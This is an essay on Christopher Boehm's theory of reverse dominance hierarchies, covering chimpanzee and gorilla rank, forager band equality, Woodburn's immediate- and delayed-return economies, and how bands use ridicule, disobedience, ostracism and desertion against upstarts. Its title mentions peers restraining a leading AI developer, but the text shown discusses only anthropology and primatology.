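# Reverse dominance hierarchies: how forager bands restrain would-be dominants, and whether peers could restrain a leading AI developer

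## Power among apes and in foraging bands

A reverse dominance hierarchy is a group whose ordinary members act together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. Boehm (1993) proposed the idea to explain why people who live by hunting and gathering in small nomadic groups hardly ever have chiefs who can give orders. This had puzzled European travelers since the nineteenth century.

Christopher Boehm (1931–2021) was an American anthropologist who did fieldwork among the Navajo. Crable's *Anthropologist Christopher Boehm explored human conflict and moral origins* recounts that in the 1960s he also spent two years with a Montenegrin tribe at the head of the Morača River. There he studied how clans managed feuds that were often lethal. In 1981 and 1982 he searched a Harvard library for reports on hundreds of societies without strong leaders. In 1984 he went to Gombe, in Tanzania, to watch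 wild chimpanzees under the primatologist Jane Goodall. In both Montenegro and Gombe he studied how groups handle conflict, and he traced much of it to males competing for status.

### Rank among chimpanzees and gorillas

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking in which higher individuals take resources or compliance from lower ones by force or threat. The top individual is called the alpha. Chimpanzees have a steep hierarchy. Their communities usually number 50 to 100 animals. *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999) describes a roughly linear ranking among the adult males, in which the alpha outranks everyone, the second male outranks everyone but the alpha, and so on.

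A male chimpanzee begins to climb in rank in adolescence. He first displays at the lowest-ranking females, charging about with his hair on end, dragging branches and flinging rocks, until they greet him with pant-grunts, the call chimpanzees use to acknowledge a superior. He then moves on to the more formidable females, some of whom have allies and beat him back. Once he dominates all the females, he displays at the weakest adult males. Many males get no further. Those who reach the top often do so through a coalition (two or more individuals on the same side of a conflict), which is a common way to unseat an alpha. One partner then takes the alpha's place, and the other either stays on as his ally or finds a new partner to help bring down the new alpha.

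Size alone does not determine a male chimpanzee's rank. Goblin, the alpha at Gombe when Boehm worked there, was small, while Jomeo, the largest male in the study group, ranked near the bottom. Goblin eventually lost his position to Wilkie, an unlikely contender who badly wounded him in a fight over a female, and Goblin fell to a low rank among the males.

Such fights are rare while a hierarchy is stable. The alpha displays often, the others scream and run for the trees, and nobody gets hurt. A subordinate can show that he is no threat by crouching, bobbing, flattening his hair or baring his teeth in a fearful grin. Ignoring a superior's display amounts to a challenge, as Boehm learned himself. Goodall had told him to keep one hand on a tree whenever he watched the males, as smaller chimpanzees do, but after a few quiet days he stopped. Goblin rushed at him and, by Crable's account, threw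 him some ten feet.

An alpha male's rank gets him food and matings. Goblin could take nearly anything he wanted from the others, but Boehm once watched Jomeo keep most of a young bushpig he had seized from baboons, even with Goblin and several other high-ranking males crowding around him. Goodall later explained to Boehm that possession can briefly reverse the ranks, as when a low-ranking male holds prey he caught himself.

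An alpha chimpanzee, whom Boehm calls a "bully", does not govern much, however. He breaks up fights, usually by charging at the fighters and sitting down between them. But each animal decides for itself where to feed and whether to join a hunt or a border patrol. If the other males had deserted Goblin in the middle of a patrol, he could not have brought them back or punished them.

A mature male mountain gorilla, or silverback, is almost twice the size of a female and lives with a harem in a group of perhaps half a dozen adults. He decides where they travel, stops their quarrels and fights off the many males who have no mates. His grown sons often leave because he hinders their mating, and some later try to take over another male's harem. Contests between males are therefore much less frequent than among chimpanzees, but the outcome of each matters far more, since the winner gains the females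 and may kill the loser's infants. A silverback also comes closer to ruling than a chimpanzee alpha does, because his group stays together all day and follows him.

Boehm ranks chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos toward the despotic end of a scale that the biologist Sandra Vehrencamp devised in 1983, even though bonobo females form coalitions that hold male power in check. A major factor in Vehrencamp's theory is how easily subordinates can leave. Strong dominance should evolve more readily where leaving is hard, because otherwise a harsh alpha would drive away the companions he needs against predators and rival groups. Male chimpanzees fit this well, since neighbors are likely to kill a male who tries to change communities, so he stays and submits. Gorillas fit it less well, because silverbacks are despotic even though young males can leave.

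### The mobile forager band

A mobile forager band is a group of a few dozen people who live by hunting and gathering and move camp several times a year. Much of the best evidence about such bands comes from a few peoples, including the !Kung of the Kalahari, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Mbuti of the central African forest.

James Woodburn, an anthropologist who lived with the Hadza, described such groups in his 1982 paper *Egalitarian Societies*, long extracts of which appear in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*. A camp usually holds a dozen or two people, and its membership keeps changing. Richard Lee, who worked among the !Kung, found camps of ten to thirty that changed from day to day, mostly because people were visiting one another. About 13 percent of the population moved permanently to another camp each year, and another 35 percent divided their time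 equally among two or three camps. A newcomer related by blood or marriage to someone in the area gets a full share of its food and water as long as he is polite. A forager can therefore easily move away from a disagreeable neighbor, unlike a male chimpanzee.

A camp of that size contains only a handful of grown men, and in most bands they hunt the big game while women gather. Lee reports in *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in an egalitarian society* that !Kung women supply more of the diet than men do, and that the same is true of many other foragers in warm climates, but Boehm cites a broader comparison in which men bring home more calories overall. This division of labor is not universal. Among the Agta of the Philippines, women hunt wild boar in groups, using dogs and bows.

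Inequality could most easily arise from hunting large game, because a few men make most of the kills and a large carcass is more than one household can eat. Yet the whole camp shares the meat, and custom keeps the hunter from treating it as his. A Hadza man who has shot a big animal comes back, sits down quietly with the other men and lets them notice the blood on his arrow shaft. He also doesn't store meat for later. People in both Hadza and !Kung areas know how to dry meat into light strips that keep and are easy to carry, but successful hunters get no chance to turn stored meat into wealth or a following.

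Forager bands are usually said to make decisions by consensus. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of four African forager groups, describes leaders as people who guide a discussion toward agreement but have no power to impose one. Hadza decisions may be less orderly than that. When a camp is due to move, some men announce that they are going and where. Others wait to decide until the move has begun, then go along, stay put or head somewhere else. Outsiders have often found this lack of authority hard to believe. Boehm repeats a story from Lucas Bridges, a missionary's son in Tierra del Fuego, about a visiting scientist who would not believe that the local Ona people had no chiefs. Bridges called over an Ona man named Kankoat, who was too polite to contradict the guest and assured him that they had many: "The men are all captains and all the women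 are sailors."

Kankoat's joke reflects a real limit on equality in these bands. When anthropologists call a band egalitarian, they mainly mean that its adult men treat one another as equals in the affairs of the camp. Woodburn restricts his general claims to men for this reason, though he notes that women in these societies have far more independence than in most others. Within the household, husbands often dominate wives, though how much varies widely between peoples, and parents control children as they do everywhere.

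### Immediate and delayed return

Many people who lived by hunting, fishing and gathering were not egalitarian. Woodburn's 1982 paper became famous for distinguishing egalitarian foragers from the others by how long people wait for the return on their work.

In an immediate-return system, people go out, come back with food, and eat it that day or over the next few days. They do little to process the food and don't store it. Their tools take skill but not much time to make, so anyone can replace a lost one. Woodburn classed six societies as immediate-return, including the !Kung, Hadza and Mbuti.

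In a delayed-return system, people hold rights over assets that pay off later. Woodburn lists four sorts: valuable equipment such as boats, nets, weirs and beehives; processed food kept in fixed dwellings; wild herds or plants that people have tended and improved; and the rights that men hold over their female relatives, whom they give in marriage to other men. Practically all farming and herding systems are also delayed-return.

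Someone who has put months into a crop or a fish weir depends on particular people to help with the work, respect his claim and defend the yield until he can collect it, and they depend on him. A Hadza man also needs other people, but he does not need any particular person, so no one has much power over him. If someone tries to push him around, he can move elsewhere and eat just as well.

Woodburn admitted that some peoples fall awkwardly between his categories. Thomson and colleagues point to foragers who share food freely but may still control whom their daughters marry or assert claims to land. They favor a continuum from strongly to weakly egalitarian, which the anthropologist Susan Kent proposed in 1993. Their own comparison of four groups broadly fits Woodburn's scheme, since the only group that leaned toward delayed return had fewer practices for keeping people equal, but one group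 is weak evidence for a rule.

### Knauft's U-shaped path

In *Violence and Sociality in Human Evolution* (1991), the anthropologist Bruce Knauft argued that political hierarchy has followed a U-shaped curve over the course of human evolution. Hierarchy was steep in an ancestor that presumably resembled today's great apes, then stayed low for a long period when people lived in bands like those Woodburn described. Some time after people domesticated plants and animals, it rose again, first in chiefdoms with hereditary leaders and then in kingdoms and states. The journal *Current Anthropology* published the article with comments from Boehm and others, and Boehm retells the argument in his book.

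Our ancestors inherited a taste for rank, but seem to have lost it for a very long time, perhaps millions of years, and then recovered it within a few thousand. The recovery seems too fast to be the result of new instincts. The loss is also hard to explain. Hawkes points out in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* that a lack of wealth alone cannot explain a lack of hierarchy, because male dominance hierarchies occur in all the great apes, which own nothing.

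The depth and evenness of the curve's low stretch are uncertain, because nobody can observe the politics of people who lived 50,000 years ago and the curve relies on recent foragers to stand in for them. Thomson and colleagues report a serious objection from Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki, who argued in 2022 that recent foragers are poor stand-ins, since many of them live on marginal land and deal with farming neighbors. Singh and Glowacki argued that some populations were settled, stratified and capable of large-scale cooperation long before agriculture. David Graeber and David Wengrow made a similar case in 2021. Thomson and colleagues found a hint of the same variety when they searched a worldwide ethnographic database for passages about status among hunter-gatherers. The first 400 paragraphs they coded described hierarchy more often than equality, though they caution that their search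 terms may have skewed the result.

So foraging societies, at the bottom of the U, may have varied in how equal they were. The right-hand side of the U is uneven too, because Boehm found many farming and herding tribes whose leaders had no more power than a forager headman. But even if only some of our ancestors lived as the Hadza do, we still have to explain how apes with a strong tendency to form hierarchies gave rise to people who live without them.

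Anthropologists have explained equality among foragers in two broad ways. The first is that equality is largely a by-product of how foragers get their food, which leaves them without the means of hierarchy. People who carry everything they own cannot pile up goods, and a would-be chief has trouble building authority over a camp whose members keep changing, as Colin Turnbull suggested of the Mbuti. Max Gluckman pointed to the absence of specialized trades. Jerome Lewis stresses that nobody among the Yaka of central Africa can withhold what others need to live.

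The second answer, Boehm's, is that foragers have would-be chiefs like everyone else and deliberately keep them down. He holds that the disposition to dominate persisted through the low stretch of the curve, and that ordinary members of the band, who disliked being dominated at least as much as they liked dominating, combined to hold it in check. Woodburn partly supports both answers. He thought this kind of equality was possible only in an immediate-return economy, but he also noticed that foragers frown on hoarding even beads and arrowheads, which are light enough to carry easily. Boehm grants that mobility and meat sharing help, but disputes that they would be enough if nobody actively resisted.

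## What a reverse dominance hierarchy is

Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, starts from individuals who dislike being dominated. In a small community, they express this dislike in a shared ethos and act on it together until it amounts to a social policy. He calls the result a reverse dominance hierarchy because "rather than being dominated, the rank and file itself manages to dominate" (reprinted in P2P Foundation, *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*). They do this by forming a single political coalition, which can restrain even the leaders they chose.

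Boehm applied the term to foragers, to farming and herding tribes without chiefs, and to budding chiefdoms whose chief has little authority. Strong chiefdoms, kingdoms and early states have what he calls "orthodox" hierarchies, which follow the same pattern as those of the African great apes. People in such societies may still act against abuses of power, but they do not hold equality as an ideal.

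### The parts of the definition

The definition combines a wish to dominate, a dislike of being dominated, a coalition of the whole group, and a readiness to punish.

A reverse dominance hierarchy requires that individuals still want to dominate. Boehm (2000), in *Conflict and the Evolution of Social Control*, points out that squirrel monkeys live on fairly equal terms because they have no strong inborn tendency to dominate or submit. He thinks humans are more like chimpanzees in this respect.

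Several researchers dispute this view of people and argue that coercion now has little or nothing to do with human status. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich review the dispute in *Dominance in Humans* and disagree with them. They cite studies in which infants of six to ten months expect the larger or stronger of two individuals to get a contested resource. This suggests that people are quick to recognize dominance, but doesn't show that they want it. The review's more relevant finding is that dominant people have more social influence and more reproductive success, even apart from any respect they earn by their skills.

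People who would like to dominate can also hate being dominated. Since only one man in a camp can be the alpha, most of the men stand to gain by agreeing to have no alpha. Chimpanzees resent their superiors too, but foragers, unlike chimpanzees, can use language to agree on what counts as bullying and to tell one another about incidents that only the victim saw.

Unlike the alliances male chimpanzees form to unseat an alpha, the coalition does not put one of its own members in the vacant position. It also has to include nearly everyone. Boehm, in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic*, gives a practical reason: if half the band moved against a man and his supporters defended him, the fight could do far more damage than he had done. Boehm suspected that small size and equality reinforce each other, because small groups can unite more easily against a leader,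 and people who refuse to take orders tend to split into separate groups.

Finally, the coalition must be prepared to act against an upstart, a member who tries to command, belittle or intimidate his peers. If the group had the right values but only complained about a bully, he would still be in charge. Sanctions range from criticism to killing. Boehm describes the band as a watchdog that will use force if necessary, though milder pressure is often enough.

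### Why Boehm calls it a hierarchy

Boehm argued that forager bands have a hierarchy in which the subordinates are so firmly in control that there seems to be no hierarchy at all. He came to think this illusion had misled the many anthropologists who thought foragers were "just naturally equal."

In a band, the members acting together use force or threats to make any single member comply, as an alpha does with those below him. So the group ranks above each individual, including the strongest man. Everyone occupies both positions, since each member joins in rebuking others and can be rebuked himself.

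According to a review of his 1999 book in American Scientist, Boehm chose the term so that readers would not think egalitarian societies lack competition or social order. The word "reverse" can also mislead, by suggesting that each weak man now outranks the strong one. Primatologists use a more careful term, "leveling coalition", which Zeng and colleagues define as a coalition that reduces the inequality that comes with rank without changing the order of ranks. The best fighter in a camp can still beat any other man one on one, but he gains very little from this because the others confront him as a group.

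### Automatic leveling

Leveling is any action or circumstance that keeps one member of a group from becoming more powerful than the others. In 1967 the American anthropologist Morton Fried explained equality among foragers by "leveling mechanisms." Most of those he had in mind were automatic, meaning that outside conditions limited hierarchy whether or not anybody wanted them to. The standard example is nomads' inability to accumulate goods.

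Later anthropologists found that leveling also happens automatically among settled people, without anyone setting out to keep others down. The extracts from Boehm's article in P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* list many examples. Cattle herders can lose their wealth through bad luck. Some farmers gamble, which also has a leveling effect. In New Guinea, a "big man", who wins followers through exchange and generosity, tends to rise and fall in a predictable cycle.

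Boehm objected that none of these mechanisms could explain equality in general, since most egalitarian peoples are not nomads and only some gamble or keep cattle. He credited Richard Lee and James Woodburn with noticing, before he proposed his general theory, that foragers also keep one another equal on purpose. Both can happen in the same band, where frequent moves may keep a good hunter poor while his campmates make sure he stays modest.

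### Counterdominance

Dave Erdal and Andrew Whiten disputed Boehm's term in 1994. They preferred "counterdominance", meaning resistance to being dominated, which individuals may offer without acting as a group. Someone who ignores an order, insists on his share of the meat or walks away from a bully is refusing to be dominated, without dominating the bully or needing anyone's help. If everybody in a camp does this, a would-be chief fails to gain power even though no coalition forms against him.

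Subordinates can also restrain a dominant individually, without uniting. They have what Zeng and colleagues call leverage when they provide something that force cannot extract, such as willing help in a hunt or a fight. A dominant who needs that help has to treat them better. Fear of a single victim can also restrain a dominant. Woodburn thought that Hadza men were wary of bullying one another partly because any man could kill another by stealth, at little risk to himself.

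Boehm made a similar distinction in his 2000 article. He classed retaliation by an injured man and his close relatives alone as self-help. He called even joint action by members of a band "individualistic" when they act because each feels personally threatened. In a moral community, as he uses the term, members also step in when a quarrel threatens none of them directly, because it spoils life for the whole camp.

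One way to tell reverse dominance from counterdominance is to ask whether people the upstart has not harmed also help resist him. This is often hard to establish. When several people in a camp make fun of a boastful hunter, they may be acting as a coalition, or each may just be annoyed with him. Boehm's stronger claim needs evidence that they act together, whereas counterdominance could explain much of the everyday friction in a band without coordinated action.

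### Prestige and anarchy

Foragers know who the best hunters are and may follow their advice. Such hunters have prestige, the status people freely give someone for skill or knowledge. Zeng and colleagues explain prestige as a kind of exchange in which people defer to an expert so that they can stay close to him and learn. They admire him and seek him out, whereas they fear and avoid a dominant individual. A reverse dominance hierarchy can therefore include men with great prestige.

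Prestige can turn into dominance. An admired man attracts followers, and with their support he can punish people who cross him, including those who never agreed to follow him. This gives a band some reason to be wary even of its most useful members. A successful Hadza hunter comes home quietly, so his skill feeds everyone without giving him much chance to use it for personal advantage.

A band has no ruler, but its members are subject to the authority of the group as a whole. In the forager communities Boehm describes, people agree on which acts are wrong, gossip about who has committed them and put pressure on the offender, whether for stealing, cheating or being bossy. Boehm suggested that bullying was the first behavior humans treated as a moral offense, because subordinate apes already combine against those above them, and that rules against theft, lying and other offenses came later.

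### The egalitarian ethos and its leaders

Boehm uses the term "egalitarian ethos" for the shared values by which a group condemns bossiness, boasting and stinginess. He reports that mobile bands on different continents condemn very similar behavior. Under this ethos, people can differ and can admit that some hunt better than others, but they must treat one another with respect and keep differences in ability from becoming differences in power.

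There was also a material reason for such values. A band that lives partly on large game does best if each kill feeds everybody, because any hunter can go a long time without success. Boehm thinks foragers understand this quite well. A bully who took the biggest share would ruin the arrangement, as high-ranking chimpanzees do when they take most of the meat. The ethos also includes praise and respect for generous people, which ethnographers report less often.

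When Lee asked a !Kung man whether his people had headmen, the man said that of course they did, and added that "each one of us is headman over himself." Kankoat made a similar joke when he said that all the Ona men were captains. Both men took a word for someone who commands others and applied it to everybody, which leaves the word with very little meaning.

The people who guide a band's discussions are often successful and forceful, but the others expect them to be generous and modest. The Arapaho, who hunted bison on the Great Plains of North America, wanted chiefs who were strong toward outsiders and humble at home. This is a lot to ask of one man, since someone forceful enough to confront an enemy presumably also has the temperament to bully his neighbors. The Arapaho example shows that egalitarian people may value a forceful character and object only when it is used against them.

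Restraining their leaders makes forager bands weak peacemakers. Boehm notes that a forager leader, unlike a chimpanzee alpha, has too little power to do much about a serious quarrel. The group handles quarrels better at an early stage, sometimes by staging a duel that lets both sides work off their anger. Once a dispute turns deadly, nobody has the authority to end it.

### Hard cases

Suppose a band has had no upstart for years. Does it have a reverse dominance hierarchy? In an ordinary hierarchy, rank works like a convention about who gives way. Zeng and colleagues summarize game-theory models in which two animals meet over a piece of food and can either split it peacefully or fight for all of it. Fighting is harmful, but both animals can avoid the harm by following a convention, even an arbitrary one such as letting the first to arrive have the food. In these models, animals that follow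 the convention replace those that always fight and those that always share. Rank is a similar settled expectation about who will yield, so the chimpanzees at Gombe still had a hierarchy on days when nobody fought.

A band in which no one openly tries to dominate still has a reverse dominance hierarchy if its men hold back because they expect the others to unite against anyone who tries. From outside, such a band looks much like one whose members have no wish to dominate. The best evidence for telling them apart is how people respond to small offenses. Foragers watch closely for signs of a domineering character, such as giving a command or keeping too much meat, and they react before any real bullying has begun. Boehm's term would probably not fit a band that let such things pass without comment.

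A band in which husbands dominate their wives is a harder case. Boehm explicitly leaves aside domination within the family. He treats the family heads as the political equals, who hold one another in check. A reverse dominance hierarchy can therefore coexist with a small orthodox hierarchy in every household.

Yet women take some part in the coalition. They can gossip and criticize as men can, and Boehm writes that the coalition keeps any male "(or female)" from gaining ascendancy over the other adults. He also says that foragers treat a serious conflict between any two people as the whole group's problem, so a violent marriage could become the band's business, although a wife's everyday obedience might not. The term "reverse dominance hierarchy" still applies to a band where wives obey their husbands, but one has to specify whose dominance the group reverses, because just calling the band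 egalitarian describes the men's situation as if it were everyone's.

The Gebusi of New Guinea, among whom Knauft did fieldwork, killed people they took to be sorcerers. Those people also had a reputation for unusual aggression, so the killings looked much like the execution of a bully. But Knauft believed that the Gebusi were not consciously singling out aggressive people. Boehm therefore set the case aside, and elsewhere in the article he listed Knauft's work on witchcraft killings under automatic leveling. This fits his definition of a reverse dominance hierarchy, which requires that group members intend to restrain a dominant individual. Killings that remove aggressive men without that intent don't meet the definition, even if they have the same effect.

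Intentions are hard to establish, however, especially at second hand. People may accuse a man of sorcery because they sincerely fear his magic, because he has pushed them around for years, or both, and they may not separate the two. Boehm did count a case from Australia in which the Iliaura handed a man over to a vengeance party from another people. The ethnographers who recorded it described him as "very quarrelsome and strong in magic."

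## Ridicule, disobedience, ostracism and desertion

Foragers rarely begin with harsh measures against an upstart. Boehm ranks the sanctions he found by severity. Criticism, ridicule and disobedience are moderate. Ostracism, expulsion, deserting a leader and deposing him are strong, and execution is the most severe. He thinks most would-be dominants test how the others react and back down before the group has to do anything drastic.

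The best count of the milder sanctions comes from the Kalahari. In *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen*, Wiessner (2005) analyzed her notes on 308 conversations among the Ju/'hoansi, or !Kung. She made about half of these notes in 1974, when the Ju/'hoansi still got at least nine-tenths of their food by foraging, and the rest in 1996 and 1997, when they lived in permanent villages and foraged for less than a third of it. During set hours, she wrote down whatever people talked about whenever more than three were present. In 171 of the conversations, someone mocked, criticized or complained about someone else, all of which she counts as punishment. People praised someone in only 22, and only once for generosity.

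### Gossip

Before a band can act against a bully, its members have to find out, through gossip, that he bullies more than one of them. Boehm compares what they learn by gossiping to a dossier that the band keeps on each person, with good points as well as bad. People first talk in twos and threes, where they can learn whether others share a grievance without committing themselves. If enough of them do, they can come to an agreed view and then act openly.

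Gossip hurts the target's reputation when he isn't there to defend himself, so the gossipers risk little. Boehm doesn't think people gossip in order to control anyone, and they plainly enjoy it, but it can still restrain people because everybody knows it goes on and most foragers care what their neighbors think of them.

The Ju/'hoansi also often criticize people to their faces. In 69 percent of the cases Wiessner recorded, the target was present or within earshot, and on a quiet evening a shouted complaint could reach every hearth in the camp. The target was absent in only 10 percent of cases, in which people were gathering support for a later confrontation. But Wiessner did not record conversations between two or three people, so she probably missed much of the gossip.

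Gossip has no effect on a man who doesn't care what others say as long as he gets his way. It can also be wrong. The Ju/'hoansi themselves judged that about 6 percent of the criticisms arose only from jealousy over someone's possessions. In each of these cases the others eventually told the complainer to be quiet, so camp members do check some accusations.

### Ridicule and criticism

In the most famous case of forager ridicule, the target was an anthropologist. Lee (1969), in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, describes buying an ox for a Christmas feast to thank the !Kung for a year of cooperation. They thought he was a miser because he kept a two-month supply of canned food and shared none of it, fearing that sharing would disturb his study of how they fed themselves. The ox weighed about 1,200 pounds, and he calculated that it would provide at least four pounds of meat for each of 150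 guests.

For the next ten days, one visitor after another told Lee that he had bought a bag of bones. A woman named Ben!a asked whether he expected them to eat the horns. An old man known for his fierceness warned that people would fight over so little meat. Lee looked for a second animal, couldn't find one, and thought about spending Christmas alone in the bush. When the butchers cut into the ox on Christmas morning, they found a layer of fat about two inches thick, and everyone but Lee rolled on the ground laughing. The group danced and ate for two days and nights.

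Lee then learned that the !Kung treat their own hunters the same way. A man who has killed something big must sit in silence until someone asks what he saw, and then answer that he saw nothing, or perhaps something tiny. The people who go out with him the next morning to carry the meat complain that he has dragged them all that way for a pile of bones. He has to agree and suggest leaving most of it to the hyenas. A hunter and healer named Tomazo told Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of the others as his servants. "We refuse one who boasts, for someday his pride will make him kill somebody," he said, adding that the insults "cool his heart." Lee decided that he had been a fair target too, since he was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles and had sometimes cut off people who would not cooperate.

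This ridicule keeps the hunter from openly taking credit for his kill, but he keeps his share of the meat and people still know how well he hunts. The mockers risk almost nothing, because they all join in and custom obliges him to play along. They also say the same things about every large kill, so nobody has to decide that a particular man has become arrogant and be the first to tell him so. By custom, the meat belongs to the owner of the first arrow that hit the animal, who has to distribute it. This spreads the credit further, because the men often trade arrows and the owner may not have been on the hunt.

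People also use ridicule against men who have tried to take charge. Boehm repeats Woodburn's report that when a Hadza man tried to get others to work for him as their chief, they let him see that they found it funny. Among the Paliyans of southern India, according to the anthropologist Peter Gardner, some men who tried to lead during a crisis called on the gods for support, and the others mocked both the men and their gods. The !Kung may call a man who puts on airs "Big Chief." Boehm gives each of these cases only a sentence or so, so it is hard to know whether the ridicule stopped these men or they would have failed anyway.

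Wiessner's notes on the Ju/'hoansi provide more evidence that people level upstarts as a group. Groups of three or more people made all 29 of the complaints she recorded about what she calls big-shot behavior, whereas individuals made 31 of the 43 complaints about relatives who neglected their obligations. Her choice to record only larger gatherings favored group complaints, but for both kinds of offense. Boehm's theory predicts the difference, which would be harder to explain if each person were resisting only on his own behalf.

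Criticism of a big shot began lightly, with joking or a pantomime of his weaknesses, and became harsher if he took no notice. Two men in Wiessner's study kept showing off after the first round of jokes, and over the next few days the criticism of each turned harsh. The others refused to share meat with one, and he left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The second slaughtered one of his few cows and shared the meat widely.

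Open criticism is riskier than joking. It led to violence in four of the 171 cases, and people who criticized too often or too harshly became known as an "angry, sharp, or biting thing." The Ju/'hoansi reduce the danger partly by leaving some complaints to women, since a quarrel between two men is more likely to turn into a fight. Women started all eight complaints about meat sharing. The men kept quiet, but told Wiessner privately that they would give the offender nothing from their own next kill.

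The results were modest. In 39 percent of all cases the target showed no reaction, and Wiessner estimates that only a third of these people later changed their behavior. When a group punished someone, the target visibly reformed or promised to in 18 of 124 cases. In 11 of the 124, the punishers suffered some harm, such as strained relations or the loss of a camp member. Singh and Garfield (2022) interpret her data as showing that verbal sanctions were common but not very effective.

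That is a fair reading if the purpose was to improve people's conduct, but most of the offenses had nothing to do with power, and a man can keep irritating his neighbors without being able to give them orders. Wiessner asked the Ju/'hoansi which people in camp were "strong", meaning skilled and influential. Those people drew criticism about twice as often as average people. They generally took the mockery with good humor, and some got drunk or played the fool to fit in. They kept their good reputations, and Wiessner thinks the criticism may even have helped by making them look more equal than they were.

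### Disobedience

Someone who gives orders needs other people to carry them out, so his peers can stop him by doing nothing. Boehm's fullest example comes from *Never in Anger* (1970), by the anthropologist Jean Briggs. In the 1960s she lived for about two years with the Utku, a nomadic Inuit band of fewer than three dozen people near Back River in northern Canada. A man named Inuttiaq adopted her as his daughter and let her live with his family.

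The Utku had become Christians, and Inuttiaq led their services. He began telling the congregation to stand at certain points. They obeyed at first, but more and more of them ignored him, and he gave up once most people stayed seated. Nobody argued with him or rebuked him, and he remained the band's religious leader. Having to stand mattered little in itself, but Boehm thinks the others worried about what he might try next.

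Inuttiaq was hard to defy alone. He beat his dogs with unusual fury and had fantasies about stabbings and murders. He never lost his temper with people, and they feared him because they believed that such a man could kill if he ever did become angry. Briggs thought his wife ran to obey him faster than other wives did. In church, though, the people ignoring him grew from a few to the majority. They may not have planned it, and the way it spread looks as much like counterdominance as like a coalition. It worked because he could not single out any one of them.

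Boehm found similar cases elsewhere. The Arapaho let a chief they no longer respected keep his title but ignored him when he tried to assert himself. In India, a hunting party of the Birhor, a foraging people, ignored the lead of an influential shaman who knew little about hunting. The hunters may have done so only because following him would have meant less meat.

Disobedience carries little risk when a leader can't punish it. It fails when he might hurt the first person to refuse, because everyone may wait for someone else to go first. A violent man or a shaman with a reputation for deadly magic can then intimidate the whole band, even though together they could easily overpower him. Ridicule fails against such men for the same reason.

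### Ostracism

Briggs gave the Utku more trouble than Inuttiaq did. They dreaded anger, which they considered deep, lasting and dangerous, and she could not hide hers. Once, when slush fell from the iglu roof into her typewriter, she threw a knife into a pile of fish in front of visitors, and the iglu emptied at once. She wept easily and complained strongly about the frozen fish they lived on. Eventually someone preached a sermon to the whole band about the evils of getting angry, and she understood that it was meant for her.

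The breaking point came when some sportsmen arrived by seaplane and borrowed the band's two canoes, which the Utku could not replace. The visitors ruined one and then asked for the other. The Utku had told Briggs in private how much they resented such requests, though they always agreed to them. She angrily told the guide that the band depended on its canoes. He answered that the sportsmen would do without the second canoe if its owner did not want to lend it. Her protest had forced Inuttiaq to answer, and he said they could have it. Briggs strode off in a rage and cried in her tent.

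She learned from a letter that passed through her hands that the band was tired of her scolding and wished she would leave. At first their behavior barely showed it. They were still friendly and generous whenever she went to see them, but they came to her tent less often and stayed only briefly, and before long they were quietly discouraging her own visits. They warmed to her again when she stayed calm for a while, and withdrew further when loneliness made her break down.

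This went on for about three months. Then someone from outside the dispute explained to the Utku that she had been angry with the sportsmen on their behalf. They gradually relaxed, and by the time she went home they were treating her almost as warmly as before. One day Inuttiaq told her, unprompted, "I think you're a leader in your own country."

Briggs explained her treatment mainly by the emotions she had shown. Boehm adds a political reason, that she had tried to make a decision for the whole band, and regards the two explanations as compatible. Inuttiaq's remark suggests that he, at least, thought she was acting somewhat like a leader. But Inuttiaq had openly given orders himself, and nobody shunned him for it. The band also kept its distance from a woman named Niqi and her family. Niqi was bad-tempered and stingy, but she had never tried to control anyone. The Utku seem to have punished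 anger more severely than bossiness, perhaps because they thought anger more likely to end in a killing. So Briggs's story is a good illustration of how a band ostracizes someone, but weaker evidence that bands use ostracism to restrain would-be leaders.

Ostracism is safer for the group than confrontation. The Utku never had to raise their voices to shun Briggs, and they could stop whenever they liked. The harm to the target depends on how far the others go. Briggs lost company but not her means of living, whereas a forager whose campmates won't hunt or share with him may have to leave. The G/wi, another Kalahari people, pretend not to hear an offender, misunderstand him on purpose and frustrate him in other ways until he reforms or moves to another band. Boehm says he has no example of the G/wi doing this to an upstart.

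Boehm describes a case among the Aranda of central Australia in which an older man arrogantly tried to take over ritual rights that belonged to others, and the group sent him away for several weeks. Boehm counts this as ostracism rather than expulsion because the man was allowed back. The case is closer to domination than Briggs's because the man was claiming rights that gave others their standing.

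Bands can also ostracize people with little power. Wiessner reports that the Ju/'hoansi drove one woman from the area with harsh and repeated criticism for her relationships with Bantu men, and she later died. Ju/'hoan men resented such relationships because they left fewer women to marry. Most of her critics lost nothing when she left, but a few close relatives had kept silent, hoping she could stay. In another case, people accused one of the best hunters in the area of incest, and he went to live in the nearby hills. His family went with him, and other relatives kept visiting. By 1996 he was again a respected member of the community.

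### Desertion, expulsion and deposition

When a man is too dangerous to confront, the others can leave him. The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent. The Apache of the American Southwest left a chief who lied or proved unreliable and joined another band. Boehm also cites Geronimo, the Apache war leader, whose followers refused to go on with him because his plans had become almost suicidal. They may only have wanted to survive, so this is a doubtful case of leveling, but it illustrates how little power a leader has if he cannot stop people from leaving.

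A deserted leader loses everything that depended on having followers, and nobody has to fight him or even agree on a plan. The people who leave give up their camp and need somewhere else to go. A Hadza or !Kung family can usually join relatives in another camp, an option that male chimpanzees lack. Moving becomes harder once people have houses, fields or a clinic that they don't want to lose. Wiessner thinks that the Ju/'hoansi's informal punishments would not be enough in a larger society whose members moved less. Between 1993 and 2003, as alcohol spread among the Ju/'hoansi, homicide rose enormously and offenders faced few consequences.

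Expulsion keeps the camp together and makes the offender move instead. The group loses his labor and may lose his relatives, so the Ju/'hoansi usually tried to correct people without driving them out for good. One exception involved some families who had recently moved to the village of Xamsa. One of the newcomers killed a large animal and gave meat to only one person in the host village. Resentment grew, and over several months the villagers formed a coalition to get rid of the newcomers. The families built a village about nine kilometers away and were soon on good terms with their former hosts again.

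What happens to an expelled person depends on the land and the neighbors. In the Arctic, living alone meant almost certain death. But Inuit men who had fled after murdering someone or stealing a wife sometimes survived by forming colonies of outcasts that worked together like an ordinary band.

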